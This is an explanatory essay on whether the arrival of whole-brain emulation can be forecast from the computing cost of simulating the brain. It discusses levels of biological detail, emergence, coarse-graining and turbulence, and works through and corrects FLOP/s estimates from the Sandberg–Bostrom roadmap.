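# Can whole-brain emulation be forecast from the cost of simulating the brain?

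## What is whole-brain emulation, and how is its arrival forecast?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in software. It would involve scanning the brain's structure in fine detail, turning the scan into a computer model, and running the model on suitable hardware. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. Science fiction writers call this "uploading".

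Whole-brain emulation does not yet exist, even for small animals. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a lay introduction from October 2025, Schons judges that no brain model so far is fully accurate biologically. In *How far are we from human brain simulation*, written for the Allen Institute, a research institute, Muir (2026) says that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years and that human emulation might come in our lifetime. Much of the field's vocabulary and the usual way of forecasting come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

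Neurons are cells that specialise in sending signals. A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. This voltage changes as charged atoms (ions) pass through pores in the membrane called ion channels. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage. If it rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along a thin fibre, the axon, to other cells. Neurons act on one another at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which alters the receiving cell's voltage. Synapses also strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and widely regard it as the basis of memory. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which.

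Forecasters measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is, for example, the addition or multiplication of two real numbers. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a fairly simple digital neuron takes one to ten million operations per second. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the totals are large enough to be written in powers of ten. For example, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a million billion operations per second.

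### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates an old games console reproduces what the console's processor and memory did to the stored bits, so the console's games run on it. It leaves out the currents in the console's transistors, which make no difference to the game. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. They say that a simulation mimics a system's outward results, whereas an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at a suitable level of description.

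They also give a stricter version. Suppose the original system has a state x(t) at time t, receives an input I, and changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its visible output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the original only if F and f are the same rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A system with a different F and a well-chosen G might match every output and still not be an emulation. Real brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation's behaviour stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

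*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a long review of the field, makes this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

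Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that implements the same causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A model that reproduces the causal dynamics of whole neurons but gets the ion channels inside them entirely wrong is therefore an emulation at the level of neurons, but at best a simulation at the level of ion channels.

The review sets a threshold, the "minimal brain emulation", to limit what counts as an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the review's companion website. The model must cover approximately all the neurons, take its wiring from an accurate synapse-level connectome, and represent the diversity of cell types. It must treat each neuron as at least a point neuron, a unit with no spatial shape that sums its inputs and fires, and it must run on the timescale of spikes. (The review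 counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes 90% of the neurons, while the website's threshold is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.) A model that meets this standard is only a candidate. How well its predictions match the biological brain is a separate, quantitative question, and the standard gives no reason to think that point neurons are enough.

Schons, one of the review's co-authors, sets a stricter standard in his own guide. His "biologically faithful" emulation divides every neuron into several compartments, lets connections grow and disappear, includes non-neural cells and interacting systems of chemical modulation, and has a virtual body. The looser standard allows a neuron to be modeled as a single point, so the two standards differ in how much detail must be computed.

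### What would count as success

How accurate a brain model must be depends on what it is supposed to do. Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate this with ordinary computers. An emulator can ignore most of what the original machine's operating system did if it only has to reproduce the result of a calculation, but it may have to simulate the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect.

The roadmap arranges the possible goals in a hierarchy. The lowest are a "parts list", an inventory of the brain's components at some size scale with their properties and interactions, and a "complete scan", a high-resolution three-dimensional image of one brain. Combining the two gives a "brain database" that records where each part is. None of the three is an emulation, because none is a running model of the brain.

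The least ambitious goal that involves a running model is a "functional brain emulation", which produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as a waking state or slow-wave (deep) sleep. A "species generic brain emulation" shows the full range of human behaviour and the capacity to learn, but need not resemble any particular person. An "individual brain emulation" reproduces the activity characteristic of one brain. It must be more similar to that brain than to any other and keep most of its memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who know an animal should be able to recognise its emulation.

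These goals plausibly have different requirements. A model can produce slow-wave sleep if its neurons are generically correct, even if it contains no one's memories. An emulation of an individual has to reproduce that person's particulars, presumably including the strengths of a great many synapses, and let them change properly as the model learns. So evidence that a simplified model produces realistic sleep rhythms would not show that the same simplifications preserve a memory.

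The roadmap places three further goals above these: filling a person's social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom largely set them aside as poorly understood and hard to test. These goals matter a great deal to people who hope to survive by emulation. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveys views in one such community, which works on preserving people for possible later revival. It describes a 2010 proposal by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth to fix a brain chemically, slice it, image the slices with an electron microscope and emulate the brain from the images. Critics objected that such images contain no molecular information. Most people in the field conclude that they should preserve as much molecular structure as possible, since nobody can settle what detail a future emulation will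 require.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom sort possible models into eleven levels, numbered from coarse to fine. They adapted the levels from a list that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as functional modules, and the links between them |
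| 3 | Analog network population model | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
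| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined into larger assemblies |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Each level from 4 down to 10 keeps what the level above it represents and adds detail. A population model represents the average firing rate of a group of neurons, such as twenty times a second. A spiking network adds the timing of each pulse, which matters because two pulses that arrive within the same millisecond may make a neuron fire when the same pulses fifty milliseconds apart would not. An electrophysiological model usually divides each neuron into compartments, so that an input at the far tip of a branch reaches the cell body later and weaker than an input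 close to the cell body.

The next levels add chemistry. A model at the metabolome level can track the small messenger molecules that keep changing a cell's responses after the original signal has gone. The proteome level adds slower changes, such as a neuron making new receptor proteins in the hours after an experience. A model that includes the states of protein complexes can distinguish receptors built from different subunits, which may pass current differently. A model that also includes the distribution of these complexes can distinguish a receptor at the synapse, where it detects the transmitter, from an identical one stored inside the cell.

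A model at a finer level of detail needs more computing power and more measurements, though each measurement is simple (which molecule, and where). A coarser model needs less computing power but far more understanding. Physicists know the mechanics of molecules well, but nobody can write down what a region of cortex computes. Much of the appeal of emulation is that it avoids having to work this out. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a sufficiently complete database of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which the parts change one another, would reproduce the brain's behaviour even if its builders never understood how intelligence arose from it. The hypothesis depends on scale separation, which means that below some level, finer details stop mattering to the behaviour above.

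### From computability to a date

One argument seems to imply that emulation is only a matter of time. It relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical system can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. If brain activity is a function that brains physically compute, then a computer can in principle compute it too.

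The argument is sound given its premises, but it has no bearing on the cost of simulating the brain. The thesis places no limit on tape or time, so a calculation that would outlast the sun is still computable. Sandberg and Bostrom list computability as a separate assumption from tractability, the requirement that a practically buildable computer could run the model. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, grants the point in principle and asks how powerful a computer would have to be. He is asking about AI systems that match what the brain can do, which they might achieve without reproducing any particular brain, so his answer may not apply to emulation.

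Sandberg and Bostrom's way of getting from principle to date has four steps. The population model makes an easy example.

1. Choose a level of detail, here level 3.
2. Count the entities that a model at that level contains. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10⁸ populations with 10¹³ connections between them.
3. Multiply by the operations that each entity takes per update and by the number of updates per second. At one operation per connection and 100 updates per second, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
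4. Extend the trend in the price of computing to the year when that much speed becomes affordable. For a budget of $1 million, Sandberg and Bostrom arrived at 2008 from supercomputer trends and 2023 from the prices of ordinary computers.

The last step amounts to a short formula. If C₀ is the speed that the budget buys in year Y₀, C is the speed the model requires, and T is the number of years in which computing per dollar grows tenfold, then the date is

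Y = Y₀ + T × log₁₀(C / C₀).

Sandberg and Bostrom took T to be 3.7 years on the optimistic supercomputer trend and 6.4 years on the cautious one. Because the method uses a logarithm, miscounting the synapses by a factor of ten moves the date by only about five years, so Sandberg and Bostrom do not worry much about exact numbers. A project with $1 billion to spend, a thousand times the budget, could start 11 years sooner on the optimistic trend or 19 years sooner on the cautious one.

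The result is the earliest date for the computing alone, assuming the price trend continues unchanged. It leaves out the work of scanning a brain and turning the images into a model. In his essay, Schons considers data a worse obstacle than processing speed, because even a simple digital neuron has hundreds of parameters that researchers must set from experiments.

The disputed step in the calculation is choosing the level of detail at which to model the brain. Researchers can roughly count neurons and synapses, and they can check a price trend against later prices, but they have no comparable way to measure how detailed the model must be. This choice changes the number of entities, the operations per entity and the length of the time-step.

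Sandberg and Bostrom had to rely on an informal poll of the workshop participants. Most seemed to settle on levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others thought elements of levels 8 to 9 might be necessary, at least initially. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, but thought a full account of its computations would probably require level 6 or finer. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the first emulation may need more detail than later ones, because its builders will not yet know what they can safely leave out. A forecast of the first emulation therefore cannot assume the least detailed model that would work.

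Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe which biological details are necessary as a central, unresolved question that experiment and modelling need to settle together. The candidates they list include direct electrical junctions between neurons, hormones, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Sandberg and Bostrom's main forecast depends on the answer. They conclude that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrophysiological models are enough.

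## Why might knowing the parts not be enough?

Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms in a neuron, and neuroscientists have workable equations for its currents and voltages. The objection to forecasting from cost is that nobody can use this knowledge to calculate how detailed a model of the brain has to be, even if brains obey these laws.

1. The brain obeys known physical laws.
2. Memory, thought and behaviour are emergent properties of the brain. They arise from the interaction of parts that do not themselves remember, think or behave.
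3. Nobody can afford to simulate all the physics of a brain.
4. Any affordable model therefore leaves out some physical detail.
5. The laws governing the parts are not enough to work out which details a model can omit without losing the emergent properties.
6. So nobody can work out the cost of an adequate model from those laws alone.

Sandberg and Bostrom agree that a brain's behaviour emerges from the low-level properties of its parts. Euan McLean's essay *Is the mind a program?* is about whether a simulated brain would have the same conscious experience as the original. In it, he calculates that a conventional computer that fits on the Earth's surface could run a brain model in real time only if the model stayed well above the level of atoms and molecules.

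The fifth step matters most. Suppose a modeller replaces the many separate ion channels in a patch of membrane with one average current. The modeller cannot tell from the laws of electricity and diffusion whether the average is good enough, because those laws hold either way. The modeller has to compare the simplified patch with a detailed one, or with a real neuron, and then find out whether the remaining difference affects the memory or behaviour of interest.

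This argument does not show that emulation is impossible. If the brain's physics is computable, a complete simulation of that physics should have whatever properties depend on it. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a quantum-mechanical simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly suffice, even if consciousness involves quantum effects.

The argument also doesn't show that emulation is computationally infeasible. That would require the further premise that memory and thought depend on details that take too much computation to simulate. The argument assumes only that we cannot tell from the laws which details matter, which is not evidence that the computationally demanding ones do.

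Someone who has only the laws to go on therefore can't know what an adequate model would cost. It might cost less than forecasters assume, or far more. Experiments might also settle what the laws leave open.

### Reduction without reconstruction

A well-known earlier version of the fifth step appears in Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws control minds, bodies and inanimate matter, but he rejected what he called the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could use them to reconstruct the universe. A physicist himself, he was arguing against colleagues who thought that only the search for new laws was fundamental research. He held that large collections of particles have new properties at each level of complexity, and that understanding those properties takes research as fundamental as any other.

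His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes between the hydrogens by quantum tunnelling about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. For sugar, which has about 40 atoms, it makes no sense to expect the molecule to invert at all.

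Anderson uses the series to introduce a theory of how large systems lose the symmetry of their underlying laws. The series is also relevant to what a modeller can leave out. All four molecules obey the same laws of quantum mechanics, yet a chemist has to account for inversion in ammonia and can ignore it in sugar. A theorist can calculate this change, but in other cases the calculation is much harder to find. Anderson points out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, 30 years before anyone did.

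An advocate of emulation can reasonably reply that Anderson was writing about theorists who want to derive and understand large-scale behaviour, whereas an emulation only has to produce it. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of coherent oscillations, in which the activity of many neurons rises and falls together. If these arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct and complete simulation of those properties will generate them.

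The reply works for a complete simulation, but nobody has the computing power to run one. A modeller who has to simplify must first know what the large-scale behaviour depends on, and Anderson thought the laws would not supply this kind of knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom concede part of the point, saying that emulation will take some functional understanding because researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant.

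Anderson's examples do not prove that brains are hard to simplify. He warned that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in simple physical systems and how it appears in biological ones.

### Properties that nobody can predict without a simulation

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a definition of emergence that fits computer modelling better. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he described an "innocent" form of emergence that was already commonplace in research on neural networks, chaos and artificial life. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Bedau counts a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the system's starting state and dynamics.

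Some philosophers object that this definition describes the limits of our knowledge rather than the world itself. Their objection hardly matters for forecasting, which depends on what people can find out in advance. If memory is weakly emergent, simulating a brain can produce it, but nobody can learn whether a particular simplified model will have memory until someone has run that model, or at least a smaller one like it.

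Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, had already offered a reason why there might be no quicker method. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he treats every physical process as a computation. Much of theoretical physics consists of shortcuts, such as a formula that gives a planet's position next year without calculating its position on each day in between. Wolfram argues that a shortcut requires a more sophisticated computation than the system itself performs. But some physical systems can act as universal computers, able to perform any computation that a computer can if given the right starting state. No computer is more sophisticated than that, so there can be no general shortcut for predicting such a system.

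Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), which looks for a more rigorous definition, explains that the only way to know an irreducible system's state after n steps is to work through all n. Electric circuits and networks of chemical reactions can both act as universal computers, though Wolfram admitted that the known ways of arranging this were arcane. He conjectured that irreducibility is common in nature. In later work on the Wolfram Science website, he suspects that human trains of thought are irreducible too.

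Wolfram also linked irreducibility to undecidability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can be guaranteed to answer it in finite time. According to the review *Undecidability in Physics* (2024), researchers have proved a growing number of central problems in physics undecidable over the past decade. These results pose little threat to emulation, because in Wolfram's account undecidability arises in idealised limits, such as infinite time or infinite volume, and the builder of an emulation only wants to know what a finite brain will do next.

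Irreducibility is not much of a problem either if it only means that a model has to work through every moment in order, since an emulation does that anyway. It would affect the cost if it also required the model to track every small-scale variable at each moment. Wolfram did not claim that it always requires this, and he allows at the end of his paper that simpler computations may still answer some questions about irreducible systems.

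### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether a system that looks irreducible in detail can have simple large-scale behaviour. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they point out that the pessimistic argument about predicting such systems assumes a need for infinite precision, when physicists usually want only coarse information. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

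A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld worked mainly with the simplest kind, a single row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which researchers refer to by number.

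Rule 146 produces complicated, random-looking patterns. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, a cell becomes black when it and its neighbours are 001, 100 or 111, and white otherwise. Here is what happens to a run of nine black cells with white cells on either side. The spaces divide the row into blocks of three.

| Step | Cells under rule 146 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 |
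| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 |

Each block of three cells now becomes one large cell, which is black only if all three are black. The row at step 0 becomes 0 1 1 1 0, and the row at step 3 becomes 0 0 1 0 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that these large cells follow a rule of their own, rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. Applying rule 128 once to 0 1 1 1 0 gives 0 0 1 0 0, the same result as three steps of rule 146.

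This always works. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step before, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is entirely black after three steps only if it and the blocks on either side were entirely black at the start, which is what rule 128 requires.

In general, let a be the starting row, f the detailed rule, g the coarse rule, and P the operation that turns blocks into large cells. The coarse rule is exact for this example if, for every starting row and any number t of coarse steps,

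P(f³ᵗ(a)) = gᵗ(P(a)).

Running the detailed system and then blurring the result gives the same answer as blurring the starting state and then running the coarse system. The coarse system needs only a ninth as many updates, because it has a third as many cells and takes a third as many steps. Its behaviour is also much simpler, since black regions shrink at a steady rate until they disappear.

Rule 128 discards details that greatly affect rule 146's pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small segment of the starting row without changing the large cells. The difference spread without limit through the detailed pattern but had no effect on the coarse one. They distinguish this from a gentler kind of coarse-graining, which merges only states whose differences soon die out. With blocks of six cells, the gentler method reduced rule 146's 64 possible block states by only two. In this example,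 the large saving comes from not following the details.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what we want to know. Another of their automata, rule 184, is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. Each black cell is a car, which moves forward if the cell ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair contained zero, one or two cars. The resulting three-state model reproduces stretches of empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Someone studying congestion would lose little by using it, but they couldn't use it to follow a particular car.

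Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with the other 16 and do not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper, though they suspect the former. Some of the 240 results are also disappointing. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that they knew had been proved irreducible, and the simple coarse version they found for it is trivial, because it becomes entirely white after one step. They did better with a universal automaton that has fourteen states per cell. For one way of completing its partly unspecified rule, they found a four-state version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure.

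A system can be irreducible in detail and still have large-scale behaviour that takes little computation to predict. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and treats irreducibility as a sign that researchers have not yet found the right variables. Its example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature in one short equation. This is too optimistic as a general claim, because the gas law shows only that good large-scale variables exist for gases. Other systems may not have such variables, or may have ones that don't answer the questions we care about.

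One reason for caution about applying these results to brains is that neurons differ from one another. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that coarse-graining becomes easier at larger scales because the one short rule governing every cell contains too little information to generate complicated behaviour at every scale. The brain's fundamental laws may be short as well, but its large-scale behaviour also depends on billions of neurons whose different shapes, connections and histories can't all be described in a single short table.

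The other reason is that even here, knowing the laws was not enough to tell which details could safely be left out. Israeli and Goldenfeld had the complete rule for every automaton, each with only eight entries, and still had to search. They chose a block size, tried a way of merging states, checked whether this gave a consistent coarse rule, and tried again if it did not. There are 254 non-trivial ways to reduce blocks of three cells to black or white, 65,534 for blocks of four, and more than four billion for blocks of five. Their exhaustive search of these two-colour reductions stopped at blocks of four.

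### Where the roadmap needs a cut-off

A brain modeller cannot expect an exact coarse rule like the one for rule 146, but an approximate rule might be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom think an approximate rule is possible where there is scale separation, so that the finer details stop mattering. This can happen when different aspects of a system operate at scales of size, energy or time that differ by orders of magnitude.

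One of their examples is a laser. Enormous numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but at the large scale the light consists of a few patterns of oscillation, called modes, which grow and decay. A physicist can simulate the modes accurately without representing individual atoms. This is easiest when the atoms settle much faster than the modes change, because the strengths of the modes then determine what the atoms are doing on average.

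The key assumption in the roadmap is that the brain has at least one such cut-off somewhere between atoms and the whole organ. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the cut-off might lie:

- At the synapse, a simplified model of how signals and synaptic strengths change could replace the detailed chemistry.
- Between molecules and concentrations, a model could track the amount of each substance and ignore the paths of single molecules.
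- At the cortical minicolumn, a small column of neurons, the column's overall activity might matter more than that of its individual cells. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this less likely.
- At the atom, a model could treat the brain as a vast system of interacting atoms. They consider this a likely cut-off, but an expensive one.

Small disturbances in a brain can have large effects. In a 2008 experiment by Houweling and Brecht, stimulating individual neurons influenced animals' decisions about what they had sensed. This is evidence against leaving single neurons out of a model, at least in some circumstances, but it is little help in judging whether a model can leave out the molecules inside them.

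Sandberg and Bostrom also say they would be proved wrong if someone showed that the brain has no cut-off. Whole-brain emulation would then be infeasible, because influences from below the chosen level would keep altering what happened at that level. But since they count atoms as a possible level, almost any brain that obeys ordinary physics will have a cut-off somewhere. The more practical worry is that even the highest cut-off is too far down for anyone to afford emulation, though it would still be possible in principle.

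### What turbulence shows about accuracy

Sandberg and Bostrom give turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid, as an example of a system without scale separation. They say no one can predict its large-scale behaviour without simulating the entire small scale. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, so there is no gap between scales at which a modeller could conveniently stop.

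A full simulation takes a huge amount of computation. The amount depends on the Reynolds number, which is the flow's speed times the size of the object, divided by the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its density. Air moving at 15 metres per second past an object a metre long has a Reynolds number of about a million. The largest eddies are wider than the smallest by a factor of roughly the Reynolds number to the power 3/4, which here is about 32,000. A grid that captures the smallest eddies needs about that many points in each of three dimensions, so the total grows roughly as the Reynolds number to the power 9/4 and here is about 3 × 10¹³. Finer grids also need shorter time-steps, so the simulation has to update grid points something like 10¹⁸ times in all.

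Yet engineers routinely predict the average drag on cars and aircraft by solving equations for the average flow and using an approximate formula for the combined effect of the eddies. So Sandberg and Bostrom put the point too strongly. A modeller does need the fine detail, along with a very accurate starting state, to predict where a particular small eddy will be. But average drag is a large-scale property of the flow, and a model that needs far less computation can often predict it well enough.

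The approximate formulas in these models contain constants that researchers adjusted to match experiments, so the models don't follow from the laws of fluid motion alone. They tend to be less reliable when air breaks away from a surface, as it does over a stalled wing. An engineer who has tested a model only on smoothly attached flow has little reason to trust it in those conditions.

Even the full simulation of turbulence leaves out the air's molecules. It can treat air as a continuous fluid because the smallest eddies, about 30 micrometres across in the example above, are hundreds of times larger than the distance an air molecule travels between collisions. Turbulence therefore has a scale below which detail can be ignored, but simulating the flow down to that scale takes a huge amount of computation. The same could be true of the brain.

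The required accuracy therefore depends on which emergent property we want. A slow-wave sleep rhythm may be like average drag, a statistical property that survives many changes in the parts. One person's memories depend on finer details. Unlike a passing eddy, though, a memory can last for decades in a noisy brain while molecules are replaced, so whatever stores it must tolerate at least some small disturbances.

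### Designed computers and evolved brains

Some critics doubt that the brain has a convenient cut-off. We know that computers have one because engineers build them that way. Ari Schulman explains how in a post for The New Atlantis, written after researchers claimed in 2009 to have simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. Many physical properties of a processor, like the currents in the games console, make no difference to the program, and the design determines which ones. For example, a simple computer could store its symbols as magnetic marks on a tape or as patches of paint on paper, and colour would matter only in the painted version.

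Schulman argues that anyone who wants to emulate a mind has to establish, among other things, what the brain's basic functional unit is and which physical properties are irrelevant to that unit. The cat-scale simulation used the neuron as the unit and omitted nearly everything below it, a choice that Schulman says was made without justification. Small errors in such a model might disappear as noise, or they might add up to wild differences in behaviour, as small but regular mistakes in a processor can. Schulman does not claim to know which would happen in a brain.

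McLean gives reasons to expect the worse outcome. Engineers separate software from hardware so that many different machines can run the same program. A brain only has to run one mind, so the separation was unnecessary. Keeping the layers apart also uses energy. McLean says that neuromorphic computers, which fit their hardware more closely to the task, can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. Natural selection also adds new functions by reusing what is already there. He compares it to a hurried programmer who adds a feature by inserting lines throughout the existing code, until every part depends on every other.

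He concludes that no level of description of the brain is both simple enough to run and causally closed. A level is causally closed if its present state is enough to predict its next state without information from lower levels. Spikes alone are not closed, because chemical and physical processes in and around neurons affect when the neurons fire. A modeller can add those processes, but others affect them in turn, so the model keeps growing.

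As an argument about evolution, this is weaker than it first appears, because it confuses two kinds of separation. Software and hardware are separate when the same machine can run different programs. Scales are separate when we can predict the large-scale behaviour without the small-scale details. A gas has no software and nobody designed it, but it still obeys the gas law. A physicist who commented on Schulman's post made a similar point by asking whether a jet engine is a Turing machine, and whether a computer can simulate one. Engineers do simulate jet engines without modelling the atoms. They can also simulate one of McLean's neuromorphic chips on an ordinary computer without modelling every electron.

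Several readers of McLean's essay raised a different problem, that even computers lack perfect causal closure. One mentioned a laptop with a wiring fault that affected its behaviour, though nobody would include the wiring in an abstract model of the machine. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, and said that the brain probably has less of it than people expect. Another reader replied that critics who list mechanisms that might matter must also show that a neglected mechanism plays a major part in the brain's computation and would take a lot of computing power to include, even in simplified form.

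McLean argued that there are so many candidate processes that at least one is likely to matter. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to assume that point neurons will be enough. It does not show that a simulation would need a lot of computation, because a modeller may be able to represent an important process with one slowly changing number per cell. McLean also disputes a stronger claim than most forecasts need, which is that an affordable simulation would have the same conscious experience as the original brain. He treats whether a program could approximate the mind as a separate question.

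The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the Oxford workshop, gives a more general reason for optimism. He argues that the brain is a signal processor, a system whose function is to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and that signal processors depend on only a few of their physical degrees of freedom (the separate ways a system can vary). A processor, whether evolved or designed, would work badly if its output shifted with every stray vibration or change of temperature. An animal has to recognise predators whether it is warm or cold, rested or tired, and natural selection tends to remove brains that cannot.

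Hanson answers the claim that evolution had no reason to separate the brain's signals from the rest of its physics. Reliability is a reason to separate them, even if no brain ever has to run a second program. But his argument doesn't show which degrees of freedom carry the signals, or that a model can omit everything to which the brain is robust. A brain may tolerate small fluctuations in a chemical and still need roughly the right average amount, so the model would have to include that average.

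"Few" here means few compared with the astronomically large number of ways in which all the brain's atoms can move. Suppose a neuron's signals depended on the concentrations of a hundred proteins in each of its compartments. The brain would still fit Hanson's description, since nearly all its molecular motion would be irrelevant to those signals. But emulating it would take a far more powerful computer than running a network of point neurons.

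## How much does the computing cost depend on the level of detail?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would need to be to run a human brain in real time at eight of their eleven levels of detail. They gave no estimate for the two coarsest levels or the quantum level. Their highest estimate is 10²⁸ times their lowest. The table shows the factors behind each estimate and the year in which they expected $1 million to buy a computer that fast.

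| Level | Items to update | Operations per item | Updates per second | Total FLOP/s | Date, supercomputer trend | Date, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 variables in each | 10³ per millisecond per compartment | 10⁴ | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
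| Metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteome | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| Distribution of complexes | 10²¹ states and locations | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

For the metabolome row, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and track the concentrations of 100 small molecules in each, so the model contains 10¹⁸ numbers. The model updates every number each tenth of a millisecond, or 10⁴ times a second, and they allow 1,000 operations for each update. The total is 10¹⁸ × 10⁴ × 10³ = 10²⁵ FLOP/s, ten powers of ten more than the population model requires. On the supercomputer trend, each power of ten takes 3.7 years, so supercomputers would reach this total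 about 37 years later than they reach the population model's.

Shortening the time-step can add more computation than tracking more items does. A model of single molecules needs 10¹³ times the computing speed of a model that tracks where protein complexes sit. The larger number of items accounts for a factor of 10⁴, and the time-step, which shrinks from a microsecond to a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), accounts for the other 10⁹. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds or less, and a few microseconds at best, whereas an ion channel may take milliseconds or longer to open. They consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

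In two rows, the printed total does not equal the product of its factors. For the spiking network, 10¹⁵ connections times 10 operations times 1,000 updates per second is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, not 10¹⁸. Correcting this moves its dates to about 2023 and 2048. For electrophysiology, 1,000 operations per millisecond in each of 10¹⁵ compartments comes to 10²¹ FLOP/s. The printed 10²² is right if Sandberg and Bostrom meant 1,000 operations for each of the ten variables, or 1,000 per compartment at every time-step. They describe their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". Allowing the same 1,000 operations for a single molecule as for the concentration of a protein is a rough approximation.

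### What the range does to the dates

Moving from a spiking network (level 4) to a model with metabolites (level 6) delays the million-dollar date by 25 years on the supercomputer trend, from 2019 to 2044, and by 45 years on the commodity trend, from 2042 to 2087. With the corrected figure for the spiking network, the delays are about 21 and 39 years. Most participants in the Oxford workshop favoured the range from level 4 to level 6, so the delay does not come from including a far-fetched level.

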